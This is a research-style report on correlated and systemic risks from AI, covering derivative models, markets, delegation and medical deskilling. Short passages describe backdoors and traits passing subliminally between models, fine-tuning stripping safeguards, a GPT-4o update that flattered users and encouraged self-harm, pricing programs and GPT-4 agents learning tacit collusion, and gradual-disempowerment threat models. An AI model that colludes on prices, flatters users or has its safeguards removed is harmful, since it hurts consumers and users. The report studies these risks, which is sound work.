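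Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they adjusted every parameter, though their model had only 160 million parameters. They also found that transfer doesn't require a shared base model. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Sharing a base model therefore mattered a great deal for number sequences. It gave no consistent advantage when the teacher graded the student's own text word by word, which is an increasingly common way to train small models.

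When developers train one derivative on another's output, the two models will often share a base, which is the condition for traits to pass between them, because many new derivatives are built on Qwen. Filtering the data for suspicious content would not prevent this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which a backdoor passed the same way. But most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small models, and none of these studies documents a case in a commercial product.

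### How much fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards much more easily than the knowledge it absorbed in pre-training. Casper and colleagues report that even methods designed to protect safeguards have withstood only several hundred steps of deliberate fine-tuning in tests by outsiders. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning with no bad intent can weaken safeguards too. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service could easily remove its refusals and leave its biases in place.

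Nobody has a general figure for the share of derivatives that keep a given flaw, but it is possible to work out what that share would mean. Call it s, and let t be the chance that the flaw's trigger occurs on a given day. A derivative then fails with probability st, and two derivatives chosen at random both fail with probability s²t. If the flaw is the only cause of failure, the correlation between their failures is:

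ρ = s(1 − t) / (1 − st) ≈ s when t is small

The correlation, ρ, is almost exactly the share of derivatives that keep the flaw. Suppose fine-tuning removes the flaw from 9,000 of 10,000 derivatives. The average number of failures falls by 90%, but ρ is still 0.1, so the remaining failures vary as if there were only about ten independent systems. When the trigger occurs, the 1,000 derivatives that kept the flaw fail together. Fine-tuning has to remove the flaw from nearly all derivatives before they behave independently.

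### Repairing hosted and open models

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can repair the model for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Customers received both the faulty update and its reversal without installing anything.

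The 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how far one faulty update to ordinary software can spread. Microsoft estimated that the defective file CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July crashed about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of Windows machines but enough to disrupt airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. A hosted model would be easier to restore because the fault would be on the provider's servers, but payments it had already sent or claims it had already rejected would still need separate correction.

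Open weights can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. To repair a flaw in an open base model, its developer has to publish a corrected version. The developers of derivatives then have to hear about it, repeat their fine-tuning and publish new versions of their own, and so on down the line. If 80% of developers passed on a correction at each step, it would reach only 41% of models four steps from the base:

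0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The same slowness offers some protection against bad updates. A defective new release doesn't replace the copies people already run, and because users switch at different times, early adopters may discover the problem before most others have switched. Open models are therefore less likely to suffer a sudden failure like CrowdStrike's, but old flaws are more likely to remain in use.

### One well-tested base model or many

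Someone could accept all this evidence and still prefer that everyone build on the same base model, because testing is expensive and a hundred small developers are unlikely to do it as well as one large developer with outside researchers examining the same model. Some protections also work best when applied to the base model. Casper and colleagues report that developers can durably keep knowledge of dangerous areas of science out of a model by filtering its pre-training data, and one team's filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. Filtering was less successful for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

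The trade-off can be put in numbers. Take the earlier example of ten base models that each serve 1,000 products and each fail, independently, one day in 1,000. Replace them with a single base model, so well tested that its flaw causes failures only one day in 10,000:

| | Ten ordinary base models | One well-tested base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 100 | 100 |
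| Products that fail when a flaw is triggered | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The single model causes a tenth of the harm on average and has the same standard deviation, but its worst day is ten times as bad. In general, a single base model has to fail 1/k as often as each of k separate ones to keep the standard deviation the same. The single model is clearly better where people can correct errors later, but ten ordinary models could well be safer for emergency dispatch.

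The table is based on the assumption that the ten models' flaws are unrelated, which favors using ten models over one good base. If the models share some flaws, they provide less diversity than ten independent models would, and the case for one good base is stronger.

But the argument only works if the testing covers the models people deploy. The belief-bias results show that a fault can be almost invisible until someone fine-tunes the model, so the base model's developer would have to test typical derivatives as well. Companies that build on a base model would have to know which one they were using and compare their version with it before release, as *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* recommends. Current practice falls well short of this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

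## Automated systems that react to one another in markets

Automated systems that each work as intended can still do harm by reacting to one another, and even thorough testing of a base model and its derivatives would miss this. Correlated failures have a common cause, such as a shared flaw or an unusual case, whereas here one system's action changes the inputs to the others. For example, a trading program that sells shares lowers the price, and a second program that tracks the price may then sell too. The two programs can come from different companies and share no code or training data.

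Suppose that bad news lowers share prices by x%, and that every 1% fall prompts enough automated selling to lower prices by a further f%. The first fall causes a second of fx%, which causes a third of f²x%, and so on. When f is below 1, the sum is:

Total fall = x / (1 − f)

This has the same form as the formula for contagion between linked agents. Here, f depends on how much money follows similar selling rules and how easily the market absorbs the resulting sales. If f is 0.45, a 3% shock becomes a fall of about 5.5%. If twice as much money follows the selling rule, f rises to 0.9 and the same shock becomes a fall of 30%. Once f reaches 1, the selling continues until something else stops it, such as buyers who think shares have become cheap.

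### Selling rules in 1987 and 2007

In the 1980s many American pension funds bought portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fell so that a portfolio would stay above a chosen minimum. One simple version of the rule keeps three times the difference between the fund's value and its minimum in shares, and the rest in cash. A fund with $100 million and a minimum of $80 million would therefore hold $60 million in shares. If share prices fell by 10%, its shares would be worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. The rule would then allow only 3 × $14 million = $42 million in shares, so the fund would have to sell $12 million, a fifth of its original holding.

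The *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms* (1988), the official American inquiry into the crash of October 1987, estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion was managed under such rules. Stock prices fell about 10% in the three days to Friday 16 October. The task force calculated that the rules called for at least $12 billion of sales in response, but portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion by then. Other traders knew that the rest was coming and sold first. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and portfolio insurers accounted for about 40% of trading in stock-index futures, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders.

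Portfolio insurance probably didn't cause the whole crash. Richard Roll compared 23 national markets in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) and found that most fell by more than 20% that month, even though portfolio insurance was rare outside the United States. The American figures are good evidence that automatic selling can deepen a fall, but not that it started the crash.

In August 2007 a similar loop affected funds that chose shares with statistical models. A typical fund bought the shares its model rated highly and sold short those it rated poorly; that is, it sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Gains and losses from general market movements would then roughly cancel out. Yet many of these funds lost heavily between 7 and 9 August, in a week when the market as a whole rose slightly.

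Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed an explanation in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* In their account, a large fund that needed cash closed its positions quickly, selling its favoured shares and buying back those it had bet against. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and the losses forced some of them to close positions too, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so they tested the idea by running a simple, well-known strategy on that week's prices. It lost 6.85% in three days and gained 5.9% on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed to multiply its positions by four would have lost about 27% before the recovery.

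The quick rebound suggests that forced sales had moved the prices, since the effect of bad news about the companies would have lasted longer. Nobody has publicly identified the fund that started the selling. The funds were linked because they held the same shares. They had built their models separately and kept them secret, so buying software from different suppliers would not have protected them.

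Faster trading has since shortened these episodes. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that flash crashes have done limited damage so far because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could speed up reactions in other parts of the financial system.

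### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Reactions between programs can also settle into a stable pattern that costs customers money without any crisis. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, each firm's program saw both firms' previous prices and chose one of 15 new ones. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every possible action in every situation and updates it after each round:

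New score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profits, which the researchers set at 0.95. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 responses to each, so each program is a table of only 3,375 numbers. The programs often chose prices at random in the early rounds, and less often as they learned.

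In this market, the price would be about 1.47 under ordinary competition and about 1.92 under a monopoly. The programs typically set prices between the two. In the main example, they earned about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. That share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to the high price within a few rounds. Each program had learned that undercutting its rival led to a period of low profits, and neither would have charged so much if the other had not reacted to its prices.

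The programs' slow learning seriously limits the result's practical relevance. In the main example, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the simulated rival may not resemble the real one.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. The researchers had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs were responding to each other.

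### RealPage's shared rent-setting software

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. Its software pooled private information from competing landlords, whereas Calvano's programs had access only to each other's public prices. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used rivals' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts to recommend rents to each landlord. Built-in rules called guardrails could override the model, and the department alleged that these rules tended to push rents above the competitive level.

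Competing landlords in this arrangement share a model and react to one another through it. If a landlord accepts a higher recommended rent and a tenant signs, the new lease is added to the data used to recommend rents for a competing building. One of RealPage's models predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply, and two others predict whether a current tenant will renew. RealPage almost certainly used a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP to train them.

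The department sued in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025, which a federal judge in North Carolina approved in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The terms break the loop in two places. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and it may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. RealPage must now match any limit on how far rents can fall with an equal limit on how far they can rise. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

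Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements. Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has argued that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not end their own claims. In Washington, DC, a judge cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

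The companies that settled with renters deny wrongdoing, and the settlements did not decide whether they broke the law. The litigation shows how a small predictive model can link competitors' decisions across a country, but it doesn't establish how much the software raised rents.

### Language models as traders

Ross and colleagues, whose team includes Lo from the 2007 study, tested language models in a simulated market. They divide each trader's action into two parts:

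Action = λ × (true value − price) + r

When λ is positive, the first part pushes the price towards the asset's true value. The second part, r, is everything else, such as a response to recent trends or news. If the price moves by the average action and r averages out to zero, each round multiplies the gap between value and price by 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, a gap of $20 shrinks to $10 and then $5. With λ at −0.2, as for a portfolio insurer that sells because the price has fallen, the same $20 gap grows to $24 and then $28.80. If r is correlated across traders, it doesn't average out and leaves the non-diversifiable floor described earlier.

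In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 scenarios with different prices, trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses to each scenario, removed the part explained by the gap between price and value, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs. The correlation rose with the pair's average capability, measured both by a test of knowledge and reasoning and by rankings based on users' votes. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could cut the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to about 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.5, so averaging even a very large group of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

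The result on providers is weak. The paper's text describes seven models, but its table lists eight, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whichever model the experiment left out, only three of the 21 pairs of models shared a provider, too few to detect a modest effect. Kim and colleagues did find such an effect among hundreds of models.

The link with capability is more convincing, but each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would. The two measures of capability also differ sharply for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which came second to last on the test but third in the users' rankings.

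Averaging the responses also makes models look more alike than they would in a market, where a trader usually acts on one response. Suppose two models have identical tendencies, and random variation accounts for half the variance of a single response. Their single responses then have a correlation of 0.5, but averages of five responses have a correlation of 0.83. Correlated responses are also not always mistakes, since two competent traders may react to an analyst's report in the same sensible way.

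In the second experiment, copies of one language model traded a single asset alongside noise traders, which bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and later fell to 90. With all three models tested, the average gap between price and value fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap, had the smallest average error, at about 1.33. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came next at 1.69, followed by the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 2.10.

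In the third experiment, each trader received eight comments every round, all falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. Prices became less accurate as the share of language models grew. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. After neutral comments, every order from the models had moved the price towards the true value. After the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

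The damage in this experiment came mainly from a shared input. The models mostly followed the comments, which didn't change in response to trades as real news often does. In 1987 each sale gave the insurers a reason to sell more, whereas here a trader who accepted the lower value would have had less reason to sell as the price approached it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that similar traders can be misled together, but weaker evidence that language models would set off a spiral of selling.

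Ross and colleagues also stress that the market is simplified. It has a single asset and a fixed rule for how trades move the price. The researchers ran each condition of the last experiment only three times. Real markets have institutional limits on trading, and some traders would profit by betting against a false story. Both could make the effect smaller, though links between assets could make it larger.

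Ross and colleagues describe their models as frontier models, but several are small or inexpensive versions. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, and its Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, would need about 98 trillion. The other companies don't publish their models' sizes, though names such as "nano" and "Flash-Lite" mark the cheaper products. The market simulations used Haiku, Sonnet and cheap Gemini models, so their results are relevant to models that a firm might run in large numbers.

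The same paper applies its framework to American medical billing. Hospitals could use AI to document treatment in ways that maximise payment, while insurers use AI to find grounds for refusing claims. As each side adapts to the other, billing and refusals could both increase even if the treatment stays the same. This loop is plausible, but Ross and colleagues offer no data on it.

### Observed use in European finance

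The real episodes all involved simple rules or specialised models. Evidence that language models destabilise markets by reacting to one another comes from simulations, and its relevance depends on how far financial firms let such models act. Cecchetti and colleagues collected the available surveys for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system.

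In spring 2023, most of the 85 EU banks in one survey neither used AI nor planned to use it soon. The banks that used AI relied mainly on decision trees and regression, which are much simpler than language models. They most often used it for customer support, detecting fraud, checking for money laundering, and grouping clients or transactions. Asset managers used AI, including language models, mainly to support decisions that people still made. In a 2024 survey of insurers, 50% of respondents used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance.

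These figures show little sign of language models trading against one another, but Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that they are old for such a fast-moving technology. The figures are also a poor match for the report's analysis of risk, which defines AI as systems at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that reliance on similar models could make firms respond to shocks in the same way and amplify market movements. They add that the problem is not new, because risk managers already learn from the same textbooks and four suppliers provide over half of risk-management systems. Their table linking features of AI to sources of financial instability reflects their judgement and does not estimate the strength of the links.

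Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which the European Central Bank (ECB) published in November, draws on newer evidence. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. About 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. The paper also cited data from Anthropic's chatbot showing that users handed over the work in 39% of task-oriented conversations in August 2025, up from 27% in January. Automated systems can react to one another at machine speed only if nobody has to approve each step, so this increase in delegation matters more than the number of companies with an AI tool.

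The clearest exposure in the ECB's evidence is dependence on a few suppliers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this heavy reliance on outside providers amplifies operational risk. An outage at one provider could stop many banks at once, which would be a correlated failure. It would involve automated systems reacting to one another only if, for example, the affected firms sold assets and other firms' programs responded to the lower prices.

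The ECB's concern about automated systems reacting to one another is still conditional. Leitner, Singh and colleagues wrote in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024) that widespread AI adoption might increase herding and make markets move together more. Two years later, Weistroffer was still calling for better data on how firms use AI.

### Whether model size matters

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare language models with simpler Q-learning programs, the type that Calvano and colleagues used. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. Anand and colleagues attribute the difference to the design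 of the systems, so a simpler program is not necessarily safer.

Other evidence suggests that capability can make reactions more harmful. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached above-competitive prices within a few hundred rounds, far fewer than Q-learning needs. A more capable model may therefore remove the main practical obstacle to Calvano's result. In the false-information experiment, Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and traded in the wrong direction most often. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and the false comments caused a smaller rise in volatility in Sonnet's prices.

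Model size is therefore a poor guide to this risk. The selling rules of 1987 involved no trained model, and a table of 3,375 numbers was enough to keep prices high in a simulation. The danger depends more on how much of a market follows similar rules, whether each action prompts more of the same, and whether anyone is ready to trade the other way. A compute threshold measures none of these. More capable models may learn to exploit a market faster and may respond more alike, so the largest models still deserve attention where firms use them to trade or set prices.

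Capability may matter most because firms are more likely to let a program act without approval if it has performed well. Programs can then keep reacting to one another where they would have paused for a person's decision. RealPage's settlement addresses this loss of human review: the company may not stop landlords from overriding a recommended rent, and its software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits that each landlord has set individually.

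## Handing routine decisions to automated systems at scale

One landlord who delegates rent decisions to RealPage's software has little effect. But when thousands of organisations each make a similar, sensible choice, together they can lose the staff who would have caught mistakes and the skills needed to do the work themselves again.

### When delegation pays

An organisation deciding whether to delegate can compare the cost of each decision:

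Cost per decision = price of making it + error rate × cost of an error to the organisation

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $5 to assess each claim, the clerk gets 2% of claims wrong, and each mistake costs $50 in complaints and corrections. Each claim then costs the insurer an average of $6. A small model that costs one cent per claim and gets 4% wrong brings the average to $2.01, so the insurer saves about two-thirds of the cost even though the model makes twice as many mistakes.

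A larger model at ten cents would be worth the extra money only if it cut the error rate by more than 0.18 percentage points. That is a small improvement, so organisations will often pay for a more capable model where mistakes are expensive. The small model is the better choice when the job is easy enough that both do it about equally well.

The insurer's calculation leaves out what mistakes cost its customers. If a wrong decision also costs the customer $500, the full cost is $16 per claim with the clerk and $22.01 with the small model. The insurer saves $4 per claim, but its customers lose an extra $10 on average, and over a million claims they receive 20,000 more wrong decisions.

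### Why handovers are hard to reverse

Many organisations have a person approve the system's proposals. If the reviewer catches 90% of the small model's mistakes, 0.4% of claims go wrong. If the reviewer grows used to approving and catches only 30%, 2.8% do, even though the written procedure hasn't changed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without further scrutiny, and suggests adding deliberate friction to the approval step.

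*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took a fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. These shortcuts save time and often work, so people have little reason to drop them until something goes wrong.

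User satisfaction is a poor warning sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found cases in which the model wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and users appeared to follow them word for word. Users rated such conversations favourably.

Returning work to people is harder than automating it. In the example, the insurer would adopt the small model at any error rate below about 12%. Once its clerks have left, switching back would require recruiting and training new ones. If that adds $4 per claim, switching back saves money only when the model's error rate exceeds about 20%. Between 12% and 20%, the insurer would keep a model that it would not adopt if it still had its clerks.

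*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "accumulated delegation" for a series of reasonable handovers that together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. It calls the result permanent disempowerment only if people have lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. An insurer that would find it expensive to rehire its clerks falls far short of that standard.

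### *Gradual Disempowerment* and the capability it assumes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) states the argument most fully. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and officials, and its soldiers can refuse an order. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than votes do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

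If machines take over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Competition drives the change, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Firms and workers also invest less in skills they expect machines to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

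Fixing a problem in one part of society can weaken another part. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, for example, they come to depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, neither of which requires an AI system that seeks power. In the milder one, people remain prosperous but have little say over what happens. In the worse one, they struggle to obtain necessities.

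This argument depends on capability well beyond today's small models. Kulveit and colleagues say that the process needs no single transformative advance, but they also assume that machines will outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making and companionship. Many modest advances could add up to that level, but a model that sorts insurance claims doesn't free a government from needing taxpayers. An organisation can lose checks and skills by using very simple systems, but such systems are not enough to make people lose influence over a whole society.

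### Objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but notes that people would still own the capital. Income would then flow to a small group of owners and officials, which would concentrate power among humans rather than disempower everyone. If AI systems reliably did what this group wanted, Davidson sees little reason why its members would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. He guesses that such a loss of control is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals.

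Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of Davidson's objection. They cite an argument that ownership doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly, as when England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The example also supports Davidson, because the power passed to other people. The objection seems right about the most extreme outcome, but it gives people who own no capital little reassurance.

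Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is hard to dispute for many routine decisions. But even if AI makes better decisions, someone still needs to be able to change the system when circumstances or goals change.

A slow process also leaves time to respond, and Davidson expects people to understand the problem better once it begins. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process itself weakens people's ability to respond, and that the more value a limit on AI gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it will be.

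Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on sociology to argue that the scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse and that it leaves out the resistance and conflict new technologies have usually provoked. This criticism is fair, since an argument about competing pressures needs some estimate of the opposing ones. Australia's experience with automated debt collection is evidence of how strong and how slow that opposition can be.

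### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to recover supposed overpayments from current and former welfare recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, later investigated how it went wrong. The main fault was income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, so the scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights.

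A simplified example with invented rates shows the error. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. This person earned nothing while on benefits, so A$600 was correct. Averaging gives a different answer:

Average income = (13 × 2,000) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

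Apparent entitlement = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200 a fortnight

False debt = 13 × (600 − 200) = A$5,200

The calculation would be correct for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found no errors. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. The assumption was particularly bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The payslips for those 13 fortnights would have shown the error, but the department raised debts using the average alone.

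The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier paper that called for the inquiry, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. According to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025), the commission found that the scheme pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides.

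APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. The Federal Court found it unlawful late that year. In 2020, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

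Compensation took longer. Group members received about A$112 million in 2022 under the first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval (Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the whole proposed settlement at A$548.5 million. Reuters counted A$2.4 billion in total repayments and compensation.

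Robodebt required no trained model, so its training compute was zero. It did so much harm because the department applied one faulty rule to a very large number of people. It is weaker evidence about the risk of losing the people who notice errors, because some people did notice them. The Prime Minister of Australia, a Labor leader, accused the previous Liberal government of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts. That accusation may be partisan, but the dates in APRA's overview support the claim that people gave warnings and couldn't stop the scheme.

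Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address that gap. The commission wanted front-line staff to have a way to report problems, and senior officials to hear about significant tribunal rulings. It asked the government to give people a clear route to challenge automated decisions, to publish the rules behind them so that independent experts could examine them, and to consider creating a body to audit the decisions. The case supports Jedlička's view that people resist and can win. But averaging ended three years after the heavy criticism, and refunds came too late for some people.

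### Gains and dependence in medicine

Robodebt was a bad system, but medical screening shows what happens when people delegate part of a job to a good one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancer. Some hospitals now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues reported how endoscopists performed without the software after it had become routine.

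*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study, which covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) and remained after adjusting for other factors.

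The researchers did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

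| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **6 experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary.

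The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors. Its confidence interval for them includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the fall the Polish team found. Three of the six experienced doctors got better and three got worse. The trial also relied on doctors' estimates of the size of growths, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Dependence on the software is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

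The evidence for gains is stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

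Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to check that AI was not appreciably worse, and the results met that standard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, based on earlier results.

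Radiologists who read 44% fewer scans also get less practice. The Swedish trial measured how well screening worked with the software, but not how well the same radiologists would read scans without it a few years later. A clinic could easily have better detection while the software is running and worse detection when it stops.

Let g be the gain in detection while the system works and l the loss, relative to the old standard, when it is unavailable. Delegation improves the average as long as the share of time without the system is below:

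Break-even downtime = g / (g + l)

If doctors perform six percentage points better with AI, and six points worse than their old standard when it fails, the system would have to be down half the time to cancel its benefit. No hospital would tolerate that, so on average a dependent clinic does better than one that never used AI. The risk is that a supplier used by hundreds of hospitals fails, leaving all their doctors to work unaided at once, and below their old standard. A small, narrow image detector can create this dependence as easily as a frontier model.

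### How much work people delegate, and to which models

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which studies how customers use Claude. It classes use as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input. In September 2025, automation made up 77% of business use through Anthropic's API, which lets other software call a model, and about 50% of use in its chatbot.

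Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that automation in API traffic had decreased sharply by February. Over the previous three months, though, two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share: sales outreach, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Even when both products ran Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-tier model class, Claude Code sessions gave the model more freedom to make decisions, so model capability does not fully explain the difference.

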